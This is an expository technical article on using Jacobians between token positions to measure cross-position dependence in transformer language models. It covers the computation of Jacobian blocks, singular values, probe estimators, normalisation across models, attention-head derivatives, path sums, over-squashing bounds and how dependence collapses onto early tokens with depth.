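# Cross-position dependencies in transformer language models measured through Jacobians

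## What a Jacobian between two token positions is and how it is computed

In a transformer language model, the Jacobian between two token positions is the matrix of partial derivatives of the vector at a later position with respect to the vector at an earlier one. It gives the size and direction of the effect that any very small change in the earlier vector has on the later one. Researchers use these matrices to find the earlier tokens on which a prediction depends and to compare how different pairs of tokens interact. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, computed them layer by layer in more than 30 pretrained models. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, used them to trace single predictions back to words in the prompt. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal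 Attention Space of Language Models*, compared them across models from different laboratories.

### Components of a transformer

A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments into which a tokenizer splits text. Each token has an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers that the model learns in training. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes everything after this step in terms of the residual stream. Each position in the text has a vector that starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds its output to that vector. The path that carries the old vector unchanged to this sum is called the skip connection. Llama-3 8B, a mid-sized open model, has 32 layers and vectors of $d = 4096$ numbers.

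After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. For a target position $t$ and each source position $s$, an attention head computes a weight $a_{ts}$ from the match between a query vector at $t$ and a key vector at $s$. The weights for each target sum to one. The head uses them to compute a weighted sum of the value vectors $v_s = W_V x_s$, maps the result back into the residual stream with an output matrix $W_O$, and adds it at position $t$. A layer runs many heads in parallel. It also has a feed-forward network, which applies the same non-linear function to each position separately, and layer normalization, which rescales vectors to a standard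 length before the other components use them.

The causal mask sets $a_{ts}$ to zero whenever $s$ comes after $t$. The model is trained to predict the next token, and without the mask it could copy that token from the text ahead.

### Jacobian blocks

Let $x_s$ be the vector at source position $s$ and $y_t$ the vector at target position $t$ at some later stage of the computation. The Jacobian block from $s$ to $t$ is the matrix

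$$J_{ts} = \frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s},$$

whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the derivative of the $i$-th coordinate of $y_t$ with respect to the $j$-th coordinate of $x_s$. Its meaning comes from a Taylor expansion, which Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, also took as their starting point for image classifiers. If $x_s$ moves by a small vector $\epsilon$, then

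$$y_t(x_s + \epsilon) = y_t(x_s) + J_{ts}\,\epsilon + O(\|\epsilon\|^2).$$

The blocks for all pairs of positions form a grid, with one row per target and one column per source. For a text of three tokens it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} J_{11} & 0 & 0 \\ J_{21} & J_{22} & 0 \\ J_{31} & J_{32} & J_{33} \end{pmatrix}.$$

The blocks above the diagonal are zero because the causal mask stops later tokens from affecting earlier ones, so a change at token 3 cannot change the vector at token 1. The diagonal blocks describe how each position depends on itself, and the blocks below the diagonal describe how it depends on earlier positions. A text of $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ blocks that can be nonzero. These blocks depend on the text as well as the model, so changing one word changes the grid.

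A layer Jacobian covers one layer, from the vectors that enter it to the vectors that leave it. For a layer with a single attention head and no feed-forward network or normalization, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) writes the block out in full. With vectors as columns, it is

$$\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s} = \delta_{ts} I \;+\; a_{ts} W_O W_V \;+\; W_O \sum_{k \le t} v_k \frac{\partial a_{tk}}{\partial x_s}.$$

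The identity matrix $I$ comes from the skip connection, and $\delta_{ts}$ means that it appears only when source and target are the same token. The term with $W_O W_V$ is the value pathway, through which a change at $s$ alters the content that the head copies to $t$, in proportion to the attention weight. The sum is the score pathway. A change at $s$ also alters the key at $s$, which changes the attention weights from $t$ to all of its sources, so the head mixes the same values in new proportions. An attention map shows only $a_{ts}$, so it doesn't capture the score pathway.

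Aubry and colleagues leave the identity out of their layer Jacobians because it would make any two diagonal blocks resemble each other regardless of what the layer has learned. This choice doesn't affect blocks below the diagonal, where the identity never appears.

An end-to-end Jacobian runs from the input embeddings to the final state or the logits. By the chain rule it combines the blocks of all the layers, and *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) expresses it as a sum over directed paths that move only forward through the text. Take two layers and write $G^{(1)}$ and $G^{(2)}$ for their blocks, skip connections included. The end-to-end block from token 1 to token 3 is then

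$$J_{31} = G^{(2)}_{33} G^{(1)}_{31} + G^{(2)}_{32} G^{(1)}_{21} + G^{(2)}_{31} G^{(1)}_{11}.$$

Over two layers, a perturbation of token 1 can reach token 3 directly in the first layer, directly in the second, or through token 2. The number of paths grows quickly with distance and depth, and two tokens ten positions apart in a 24-layer model are connected by more than 92 million. The software that computes derivatives sums over these paths without listing them. Because the end-to-end block is this sum, it can differ from the results for individual layers. It may be large even if the block between the two tokens is tiny in every layer, because it includes paths through the tokens between them. Large contributions along different paths may also cancel.

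Studies also differ in where the end-to-end block stops. Liu and colleagues stop at the final hidden state, after the last normalization, which gives a $d \times d$ matrix. Maiorca and colleagues continue to the logits, which gives a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the hidden-state block by the unembedding matrix gives the logit block.

### Singular values and the Frobenius norm

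The Jacobian block between two token positions in Llama-3 8B has almost 17 million entries, so using it requires a summary. The singular value decomposition (SVD) provides one by factoring the matrix as $J = U S V^\top$. The columns of $V$, the right singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space. The columns of $U$, the left singular vectors, are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space. The diagonal matrix $S$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0$. An input change along the first right singular vector produces an output change along the first left singular vector that is $\sigma_1$ times as long, and no other input change of the same length has a larger effect.

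Consider the block

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values of $A$ are $\sqrt{45} \approx 6.71$ and $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$. The first right singular vector is $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying it by $A$ gives $(3,9)/\sqrt{2}$, which has length 6.71 and points along the first left singular vector, $(1,3)/\sqrt{10}$. The input direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, which has length 2.24. A perturbation that changes both input coordinates by the same amount therefore has three times the effect of an equally large one that changes them by opposite amounts.

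The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For $A$ that is $\sqrt{9 + 0 + 16 + 25} = \sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. The squared singular values have the same sum, $45 + 5 = 50$, so if the input moves by a unit vector in a random direction, the squared length of the output change is on average $\|J\|_F^2/d$, here 25. The Frobenius norm therefore measures typical sensitivity, while the largest singular value is the length of the largest output change that a unit input change can produce.

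### Influence and coupling

The influence of a Jacobian block is its size, or the size of a projection of it. The coupling between two blocks is the alignment of their leading singular vectors, which does not depend on the size of either block.

The example above shows how far apart they can be. Divide every entry of $A$ by 100. The new block has a Frobenius norm of 0.07 in place of 7.07, a weak influence, but its singular vectors are exactly those of $A$, so the two blocks are perfectly coupled. Now take

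$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $C$ has the same singular values as $A$, and therefore the same Frobenius norm, $\sqrt{50}$, so the two have equal influence. Their leading directions, however, are orthogonal. The strongest input direction of $C$ is $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction to which $A$ responds least, and its strongest output direction is $(3,-1)/\sqrt{10}$, which is the weaker output direction of $A$.

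A strong coupling between two token pairs is therefore no evidence that either pair matters much for the prediction, and a large norm is no evidence that a pair acts like other pairs. The two properties are easy to confuse because papers use "coupling" in connection with both. Aubry and colleagues use it for a score that compares singular vectors and divides out the singular values, while *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* uses "pathwise coupling bound" for a limit on the size of a block.

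### Computing a block exactly

Software such as PyTorch computes derivatives by automatic differentiation. It records the operations of a forward pass, the ordinary run of the model, and then applies the chain rule to them in reverse. This backward pass starts from a single number and computes its derivative with respect to every input. Starting from the $i$-th coordinate of the target vector therefore gives row $i$ of the Jacobian block $J_{ts}$ for every source $s$ at once. Computing all the blocks for one target takes $d$ backward passes, one for each hidden dimension.

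For Llama-3 8B, this means 4096 backward passes per target token, and more than 400,000 to cover all the targets in a text of 100 tokens. Forward-mode differentiation instead starts from one direction at one source and computes the resulting change at all targets, so $d$ forward-mode passes give all the blocks for one source. Forward mode is therefore the better choice when a study has fewer sources than targets.

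Computing layer Jacobians requires derivatives through only one layer, so each pass takes little compute, but the results take up a lot of memory. A text of 100 tokens has 5,050 blocks in each layer. Over the 32 layers of Llama-3 8B, the full set would contain about 2.7 trillion numbers. Because of this limit, Aubry and colleagues reduced the numerical precision of models with 7 to 13 billion parameters for the experiments with Jacobians, and measured coupling on only a subset of their prompts. Finding the top $k$ singular vectors of a $d \times d$ matrix takes on the order of $d^2 k$ further operations, which is manageable as long as $k$ is small. Most of this work is unavoidable in studies of coupling, because they use the singular vectors themselves. Studies of influence use only the size of a Jacobian, which can be obtained in several ways with less work.

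### Projected rows

Liu and colleagues avoid computing the full block by choosing one direction $v$ in the output space in advance. They run the backward pass from the scalar $v^\top y_t$, which gives $v^\top J_{ts}$ for every source. Their influence score is the length of this vector, $\|v^\top J_{ts}\|$. If the source embedding moves by a distance $\varepsilon$, the target moves along $v$ by at most $\varepsilon \|v^\top J_{ts}\|$, to first order.

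A projected score needs one backward pass, whereas the full block needs $d$. Using a single NVIDIA RTX A4000 graphics processor, Liu and colleagues measured 0.027 seconds for the backward pass and 0.069 seconds for the forward pass on one of their example texts. The backward pass is this fast because it computes derivatives only with respect to the input embeddings, not the model's parameters.

However, the score depends on $v$. For the matrix $A$ above, projecting on the first output coordinate gives 3 and projecting on the second gives 6.40. Over all unit directions, the score ranges from 2.24 to 6.71. A source can therefore have the largest score under one projection and a score near zero under another. This dependence is useful when the research question determines the direction. For example, if $v$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for a particular next word, the score measures the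 sensitivity of that word's logit. The dependence is a drawback when the aim is to measure the overall size of the block.

### Random probes

Hutchinson's estimator recovers the overall size from a few projections by choosing the directions at random. Let $\varepsilon$ be a random vector in the output space whose coordinates have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated, so that $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j]$ equals one when $i = j$ and zero otherwise. Coordinates that are $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability satisfy the condition. Then

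$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon^\top J\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,[\varepsilon^\top J J^\top \varepsilon] = \sum_{i,j} (JJ^\top)_{ij}\, \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i \varepsilon_j] = \sum_i (JJ^\top)_{ii} = \|J\|_F^2.$$

The random signs cancel every off-diagonal term on average, leaving only the diagonal terms, which are the squared lengths of the rows of $J$. The argument holds for any matrix and is also used outside language models. For example, *Improving equilibrium propagation without weight symmetry through Jacobian homeostasis* (2023) applies it to the asymmetric part of a network's Jacobian.

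For the matrix $A$, the probe $(1,1)$ gives $\varepsilon^\top A = (7,5)$, with squared length 74, and the probe $(1,-1)$ gives $(-1,-5)$, with squared length 26. The other two sign patterns give the same squared lengths, so the average is exactly 50, the squared Frobenius norm. The method's weakness is the error in a single-probe estimate, which is 24 for every probe here.

Probes can also go on the input side, because $\mathbb{E}\,\|J\varepsilon\|^2$ has the same value. For $A$, the two input probes give 90 and 10, again with mean 50. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) uses output probes because each needs a backward pass through computations that the forward pass has already recorded, whereas an input probe needs an additional forward-mode pass. In a transformer, output probes are also preferable when there are few targets, because one backward pass from target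 $t$ gives the probe result for every source.

The number of probes needed depends on the purpose. Hoffman and colleagues proved that the error falls as one over the square root of the number of probes, so halving it takes four times as many. They still found one probe sufficient when they used the squared norm as a penalty in training image classifiers. With 100 images per training step, a single probe gave nearly the same accuracy and norms as the exact calculation, and training took about 1.3 times as long as without the penalty. Their probes have unit length, so the estimate must be multiplied by the number of outputs. Their algorithm includes this factor, but one of the printed formulas omits it. *Jacobian-Adaptive Weighting for Stability* (2026), on neural solvers for fluid dynamics, also uses one probe per training step and warns of considerable variance in any single estimate.

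Training averages that noise away over many examples and steps. In a map of influence between individual tokens, the noise doesn't average out this way because each block needs its own estimate. Maiorca and colleagues used eight probes for each of 128 sampled target positions per document when they measured models without attention. The remaining noise is probably harmless for ranking sources over a long document but more serious for comparing two particular blocks. The estimator is correct on average for the squared norm, but its square root has a small downward bias. For $A$, the two output probes give 8.60 and 5.10, which average 6.85, while the true norm is 7.07.

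### The gradient of the next token's log-probability

For comparisons over many models even eight probes per target are expensive, and Maiorca and colleagues fall back on a single gradient. They take the token $g$ that actually comes next in the text and differentiate the logarithm of its predicted probability with respect to each source embedding. Since $\log p_g = z_g - \log \sum_w e^{z_w}$, where $z$ is the vector of logits, the derivative with respect to the logits is $e_g - p$. Here $e_g$ is the vector with a one at $g$ and zeros elsewhere, and $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities. The chain rule then gives

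$$\nabla_{x_s} \log p_g = (e_g - p)^\top J_{ts}.$$

This is a projected row whose direction comes from the text and the model's own prediction. It requires only one backward pass per target, and every training framework already computes this gradient.

The size of this gradient is a proxy for the norm of the block, but the two can differ. When the model gives the observed token a probability of 99 percent, the vector $e_g - p$ has a length below 0.015, so the gradient can be small even when the block is large. When the probability is 10 percent, the length is at least 0.9. Maiorca and colleagues remove this effect by rescaling the scores of each target so that they sum to one over all sources. The rescaled scores measure the relative influence of each source, still along only one direction.

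*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (2026) uses a similar measure, the gradient of the probability of the model's own top prediction. This equals the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability. The paper averages the raw scores over its texts before normalizing, so texts with large gradients count for more in the final profile than they would under the per-target rescaling. As a check, it repeats the comparison by blanking out tokens, which requires no gradient.

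### What a derivative leaves out

All these methods describe the model in an infinitesimal neighbourhood of one input, so predictions for larger steps can be wrong. If a Jacobian block changes by at most $M r$ when an embedding moves by a distance $r$, the first-order Taylor expansion predicts the output with an error of at most $\tfrac{1}{2} M r^2$. Maiorca and colleagues derive this bound in the proof of their main theorem.

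They also measured how fast blocks change. They moved one embedding a small distance in a random direction and divided the relative change in the block by the relative size of the step. The ratio was of order one for every model, and lower for larger models. A step of one percent of the embedding's length therefore changes the block by roughly one percent, which supports the linear approximation for steps of that size. Replacing one word with another is a far longer step, often as long as the embedding itself. If the same proportion held over that distance, the block would change by as much as its own size, and the derivative at the starting point would poorly predict the replacement's effect.

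Saturation causes a different error, making the derivative close to zero even though the input matters. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens and gives one a weight of 0.999. The derivative of that weight with respect to its score is $0.999 \times 0.001$, about 0.001, so small changes in the score barely change the weight. A large change could still move the attention to the other token. Redundancy has a similar effect. If a unit computes the smaller of 1 and $x_1 + x_2$, and both inputs equal 1, the derivative with respect to each is zero, although removing both would reduce the output to zero.

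Ferrando and colleagues list saturation among the known problems of gradient methods, along with gradients that fluctuate sharply from one input to the next. Integrated gradients, one of the remedies they describe, averages the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline, such as an all-zero input, to the real input. In language models, Liu and colleagues approximated this average with 20 points on the line and found that the points near the baseline distort the result. They attribute much of the distortion to the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much of the attention but contributes little content.

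A slightly shifted token embedding no longer corresponds to any token, unlike a slightly brighter pixel, which is still valid in an image. The vocabulary is a finite set of points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a Jacobian describes how the model responds to small shifts away from these points, which no text can produce. A large influence therefore means that the model is sensitive to small changes in the source embedding, but it doesn't establish that substituting another token would have a large effect. Experiments that delete or replace tokens measure the effect of such changes directly, but they need at least one new forward pass for each change.

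An end-to-end Jacobian also does not show which paths through the layers carry the influence of one position on another, because it sums over all of them. Liu and colleagues count this failure to reflect the model's architecture among the limits of their method. Some studies recover part of this information by holding the attention weights and other non-linear parts fixed before differentiating. This produces a different matrix, which omits the influence that passes through the attention scores, and its entries are not the sensitivities of the real model.

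### Why raw norms do not compare across models

The norm of a block measures the change in output per unit of change in input, and the scales of both are arbitrary in a language model. If two models are identical except that one has embeddings ten times as long and a first layer that divides them by ten, they make the same predictions on every text. Yet a step of fixed length in embedding space has a tenth of the effect in the model with the longer embeddings, so all its end-to-end blocks are ten times smaller. Models also differ in the range of their logits, which changes the scale of the output. In addition, a model can raise or lower all its logits by the same amount without changing any probability. If that amount depends on the input, the shift enters the Jacobian and inflates the norm without affecting the prediction. Subtracting the mean logit before computing the Jacobian removes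 the shift.

Maiorca and colleagues measured the blocks that link each prediction to the token at its own position and found that the smallest values differ across models "by orders of magnitude". A ranking of models by raw norm would mostly reflect these differences in scale.

Comparing layers within one model raises a milder version of the issue. Layer normalization cancels the length of its input, so doubling the length of the residual stream vectors halves the effect of a fixed-length perturbation on what follows the normalization. Aubry and colleagues found that these vectors grow roughly exponentially with depth in most trained models. This growth alone can therefore make Jacobian norms decline from early to late layers, even if the model stays equally sensitive to perturbations of the same relative size.

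The usual remedy is to compare shares. Maiorca and colleagues add up the norms of all blocks that leave a source and divide by the total over all sources:

$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t \ge s} \|J_{ts}\|_F}{\sum_{s'} \sum_{t \ge s'} \|J_{ts'}\|_F}.$$

Any constant factor in the embeddings or the logits cancels, so the shares of one model can be compared with those of another on the same text. The absolute level also cancels, so a model in which every block is truly twice as strong has the same shares. Early tokens tend to have larger shares because more targets come after them, so a comparison has to account for position.

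A weighted norm makes the output side comparable across models while keeping the absolute level of dependence. Both Liu and colleagues and *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* use the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly the predicted probabilities respond to changes in the output. For logits, $F = \operatorname{diag}(p) - pp^\top$, and the weighted size of a block is $\operatorname{tr}(J_{ts}^\top F J_{ts})$. This is proportional to the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted distributions before and after the source embedding moves a small fixed distance in a random direction. An equal shift in all logits contributes nothing. Because the norm measures changes in probability distributions, its output units are the same for all models that share a vocabulary. The norm still depends on the scale of the embeddings, so ranking models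 by it requires a common unit of input change, such as a fixed fraction of the typical embedding length.

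## Theory: how attention and depth create dependence between positions

The derivative of an attention head has an exact formula with only a few terms. With stacked layers, the derivative becomes a sum over an enormous number of paths, and most theoretical results are upper bounds on that sum.

### The derivative of one attention head

Let the source $s$ be earlier than the target $t$. The query at $t$ is $q_t = W_Q x_t$, and its score with position $k$ is $b_{tk} = q_t^\top W_K x_k / \sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the dimension of the head's queries and keys. The softmax turns these scores into the attention weights $a_{tk}$, and the weighted average of the values is $\bar v_t = \sum_{k \le t} a_{tk} v_k$.

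The value pathway contributes the term $a_{ts} W_O W_V$, as before. In the score pathway, a change in $x_s$ alters only the score $b_{ts}$, because the query comes from $x_t$ and the other keys come from other tokens. The derivative of the softmax is

$$\frac{\partial a_{tk}}{\partial b_{ts}} = a_{tk}(\delta_{ks} - a_{ts}),$$

so raising one score increases its own weight and lowers all the others in proportion to their size. The effect on the average value is

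$$\sum_{k \le t} v_k \frac{\partial a_{tk}}{\partial b_{ts}} = a_{ts}(v_s - \bar v_t).$$

Multiplying by the derivative of the score, $q_t^\top W_K/\sqrt{d_h}$, gives the full block for $s < t$:

$$J_{ts} = a_{ts}\, W_O W_V + \frac{a_{ts}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, W_O (v_s - \bar v_t)\, q_t^\top W_K.$$

*Spike No More* (2023), a study of unstable training, splits the block into the same value term and score term. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) derives a single matrix formula for all pairs of positions.

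Both terms contain $a_{ts}$, so a source that receives almost no attention usually has a small block in that layer. The size of the block also depends on how $x_s$ affects its score and how far $v_s$ is from the average value. Suppose all states are single numbers, $W_O = W_V = 1$, the attention weight is 0.2, and $v_s$ exceeds the average value by 2.4. If a unit increase in $x_s$ raises its score by 0.5, the block is $0.2 \times (1 + 2.4 \times 0.5) = 0.44$, more than twice the attention weight. If it lowers the score by 0.5, the block is $0.2 \times (1 - 1.2) = -0.04$, and the influence nearly disappears.

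The score term also vanishes when attention concentrates on one token. As $a_{ts}$ approaches one, $\bar v_t$ approaches $v_s$, and only the value term remains. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) gives an extreme case, a hand-constructed model in which each first-layer head puts all but order $e^{-c}$ of its attention on one earlier token, where $c$ sets the scale of the attention parameters. The derivatives with respect to that layer's attention scores shrink at the same exponential rate, up to polynomial factors.

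The diagonal block, with $s = t$, has a further term because $x_t$ also determines the query:

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\, W_O \Big[\sum_{k \le t} a_{tk} (v_k - \bar v_t)(W_K x_k)^\top\Big] W_Q.$$

The bracket is the attention-weighted covariance between values and keys. *Echo* (2026) derives this term and proves that it, too, vanishes when attention is fully concentrated. A change in the query therefore affects the head's output most when the head spreads its attention over tokens with different contents. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) obtains a similar expression from the covariance of the values.

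*Spike No More* also estimates the size of the value term at the start of training, when attention is nearly uniform. For a text of $n$ tokens, the largest singular value of $a_{ts} W_V$ is about $\sigma_V(\sqrt{d} + \sqrt{d_h})/n$, where $\sigma_V$ is the standard deviation of the entries of $W_V$. With the dimensions of Llama-3 8B ($d = 4096$, $d_h = 128$), $\sigma_V = 0.02$ and 100 tokens, this gives 0.015. The singular values of the skip connection's identity matrix are all one, so at this stage each token depends far more on itself than on any other single token.

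By the same formula, the value terms of all token pairs within one head are multiples of the same matrix $W_O W_V$. If these terms dominated, all blocks below the diagonal would be perfectly coupled, however much their influence differed. For a fixed target, the score terms of all sources respond to the same input direction, $W_K^\top q_t$, but move the output in directions that depend on the source. A layer with several heads sums one such block per head, in proportions that vary between token pairs. The degree of coupling in a real layer therefore depends on the trained weights and the text.

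### Adding the feed-forward network

Write $A_{ts}$ for the attention block summed over all heads and $F_t$ for the derivative of the feed-forward network at position $t$. Without normalization, the block of a complete layer, skip connections included, is

$$G_{ts} = (I + F_t)(\delta_{ts} I + A_{ts}).$$

The factor $I + F_t$ acts only at the target position, so the feed-forward network can't connect two tokens that attention leaves unconnected. It can, however, amplify, shrink or rotate a change that attention has brought to the target. Two sources whose attention blocks are equal in size can therefore have unequal influence after the feed-forward network, if they change the target in different directions and the network is more sensitive to one of them.

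Layer normalization also acts within each position, so it multiplies the block by one more matrix at the source, before attention, and another at the target, before the feed-forward network. The entries of these matrices shrink as the vectors being normalized grow longer. The matrices also remove any change along the vector's own direction (after centring, in versions that subtract the mean), because rescaling a vector does not change its normalized form.

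### The sum over paths

For $L$ layers, the two-layer path sum given earlier becomes

$$J_{ts} = \sum_{s \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le t} G^{(L)}_{t k_{L-1}} \cdots G^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1} G^{(1)}_{k_1 s}.$$

Here $k_\ell$ is the position the perturbation has reached after layer $\ell$. At lag $m$ there are $\binom{m+L-1}{m}$ paths. A 24-layer model has one path at lag 0, 24 at lag 1, 300 at lag 2, and 92 million at lag 10.

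A small example shows how much weight the paths carry. Let the state of each token be a single number, set the value and output weights to one, leave out the feed-forward network, and hold the attention weights fixed. Two identical layers have the attention matrix

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0.2 & 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Without skip connections, the end-to-end Jacobian is $A^2$. Token 3 depends on token 1 by

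$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.45,$$

where the middle product is the path through token 2. Its dependence on token 2 is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.30$, and on itself $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. A single layer gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so the second layer has reversed the order. Token 1 can attend only to itself and keeps all its weight, while tokens 2 and 3 take up part of the earlier tokens' contents in each layer.

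With skip connections, the Jacobian is $(I + A)^2$, and the three figures become 0.85, 0.90 and 2.25. Token 3 now depends mostly on itself. The advantage of early tokens returns in deeper models, as the shares of token 3's total dependence show when the same layer repeats:

| Layers | Without skip connections: tokens 1, 2, 3 | With skip connections: tokens 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45%, 30%, 25% | 21%, 23%, 56% |
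| 4 | 79%, 15%, 6% | 43%, 25%, 32% |
| 10 | 99.3%, 0.6%, 0.1% | 83%, 11%, 6% |
| 24 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 99.4%, 0.5%, 0.1% |

In both cases, early tokens gain influence with depth. Skip connections keep the current token dominant over the first few layers and slow the shift toward early tokens after that.

### The over-squashing bound

Real blocks are matrices that depend on the text, so their path sum has no such simple form. *Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) gives an upper bound on it. The approach comes from research on graph neural networks, where "over-squashing" means the loss of information when a network compresses signals from many nodes into one vector of fixed size. Researchers usually measure it by the derivative of one node's final state with respect to another node's input.

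Their bound relies on three simplifications. They treat the attention weights as constants that do not respond to the input. They replace each layer normalization by division by a constant: $\beta_1$ before attention, $\beta_2$ before the feed-forward network and $\beta_3$ after the last layer. They describe the feed-forward network only by its Lipschitz constant $\sigma$, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. They also omit the value and output matrices, whose norms would change the constants. With $k_0 = s$ and $k_L = t$, the result is

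$$\left\|\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x_s}\right\| \le C \sum_{s \le k_1 \le \dots \le k_{L-1} \le t}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \left(\frac{a^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}}{\beta_1} + \delta_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}\right), \qquad C = \frac{1}{\beta_3}\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta_2} + 1\right)^L.$$

The printed versions of the theorem differ slightly in their constants, and the version here uses those from the proof. The proof replaces each block in the path sum with a bound on its norm. Attention contributes $a/\beta_1$, the skip connection contributes 1 when the path stays at the same position, and the feed-forward network multiplies the result by at most $\sigma/\beta_2 + 1$. In the three-token example, all these steps are exact, so the bound equals the true values of 0.85, 0.90 and 2.25.

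Barbero and colleagues used the bound to explain a failure of Google's Gemini 1.5. Asked for the last digit of a string of ones ending in zero, the model began to answer "one" when the string reached a length of about 300. Returning a zero from the start of such a string was considerably easier. In their account, an early token has many paths to the final state, whereas the last token has only one. But the number of paths does not determine their total weight. In the example, token 3 has only one path to itself and still has the largest dependence. They also prove that, as a string grows, repeating its last token may barely change the final state if the effect of position encodings fades with distance. This is another possible explanation for errors on long runs of ones.

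Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) extend the bound to several attention heads in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* Each factor in the product becomes $\delta_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}} + \sum_h a^{(\ell,h)}_{k_\ell k_{\ell-1}}$, where $h$ runs over the $H$ heads. The constant becomes $C_{\max}^L$, where $C_{\max}$ accounts for the feed-forward network and the norms of the value and output matrices. They ignore layer normalization and again hold the attention weights fixed. The inequality holds in general only if $C_{\max}$ is also large enough to account for the skip connection when the weight matrices have small norms.

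The multi-head bound is extremely loose numerically. Each head's weights sum to one, so the path products for one target sum to $(H+1)^L$ over all sources. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each, this exceeds $10^{48}$ even before the constant is included. The bound is more useful for identifying factors that could raise sensitivity, including depth, the number of heads and context length. Barbero and colleagues inferred that larger models and models trained on longer texts need stronger attention sinks to limit the spread of perturbations, and tested this experimentally.

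The assumption of constant attention weights raises a different problem, since it removes the score term. In the earlier scalar example the attention weight was 0.2 and the true derivative was 0.44, so a real block can exceed a bound computed with fixed attention. The exact formula suggests a repair. For $s < t$,

$$\|J_{ts}\| \le a_{ts}\,\|W_O\| \left(\|W_V\| + \frac{\|v_s - \bar v_t\|\,\|W_K^\top q_t\|}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right),$$

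which is still proportional to the attention weight. The extra term on the diagonal can join the skip connection's contribution. As long as the queries, keys and values are bounded, the bound keeps its form, with a larger constant that depends on the text.

### The limit of infinite depth

Barbero and colleagues' 2024 paper also includes a limiting case in which the output depends only on the first token. Every layer has the same attention matrix $A$, and every token after the first attends to at least two tokens. The constants are $\beta_1 = \beta_2 = \sigma = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 4^L$. The bound then becomes the entry for $s$ and $t$ of

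$$\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(I + A)\right]^L.$$

Each row of this matrix sums to one, so its entries are the probabilities of a random walk that starts at the target and, at each step, either stays or jumps to an earlier token. The walk can't leave token 1, and it eventually leaves every other token, so as $L$ grows, the entry for token 1 tends to one and all others tend to zero. The right-hand column of the table above shows this for token 3.

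This result depends on the constant $\beta_3$, which makes the final normalization divide by $4^L$, about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ for 24 layers. Without that division, the bounds in the three-token example would grow as $3^L$ for token 3's dependence on itself and as $4^L$ for its dependence on token 1. The dependence on later tokens would still shrink relative to that on the first token, but the bound would not imply that it approaches zero.

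*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that when attention layers are stacked under a causal mask, the context each token draws on converges exponentially towards the first token with depth, whatever the text means. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* adds skip connections and lets the layers differ. With the mixing matrix $(1-\lambda_\ell) I + \lambda_\ell A^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$, the context collapses onto the first token if the total mixing $\sum_\ell \lambda_\ell$ is infinite, but not if it is finite. The proof of collapse requires a positive lower bound on attention that holds at every depth.

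In the three-token example, token 3 keeps a share $1 - \lambda_\ell/2$ of its weight on itself in each layer. With $\lambda_\ell = 0.1$ throughout, 29 percent of the weight remains after 24 layers, and the remainder tends to zero as more layers are added. With $\lambda_\ell = 1/\ell^2$, it levels off at about 36 percent. Aubry and colleagues found that residual stream vectors grow roughly exponentially, which suggests that each layer's update in real models stays a substantial fraction of the existing vector's size. But part of that growth comes from the feed-forward network, which does not mix positions.

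For a finite model at the start of training, *Lost in the Middle at Birth* gives a formula for the whole profile. Let $x = s/t$ be the relative position of the source, $\alpha$ the mixing coefficient of every layer, and attention uniform. In the limit of a long text, the influence on the last token is

$$\rho(x) = (1-\alpha)^L\, \delta(1-x) + \sum_{r=1}^{L} \binom{L}{r} (1-\alpha)^{L-r} \alpha^r\, \frac{(\ln 1/x)^{r-1}}{(r-1)!}.$$

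Here $r$ is the number of layers in which a path uses attention. One uniform attention step spreads weight evenly over all earlier positions. After a second step, the weight at $x$ is $\int_x^1 dy/y = \ln(1/x)$, and further steps raise the power of the logarithm. The first term of $\rho$ is a spike at the last token, which comes from the path that uses skip connections in every layer.

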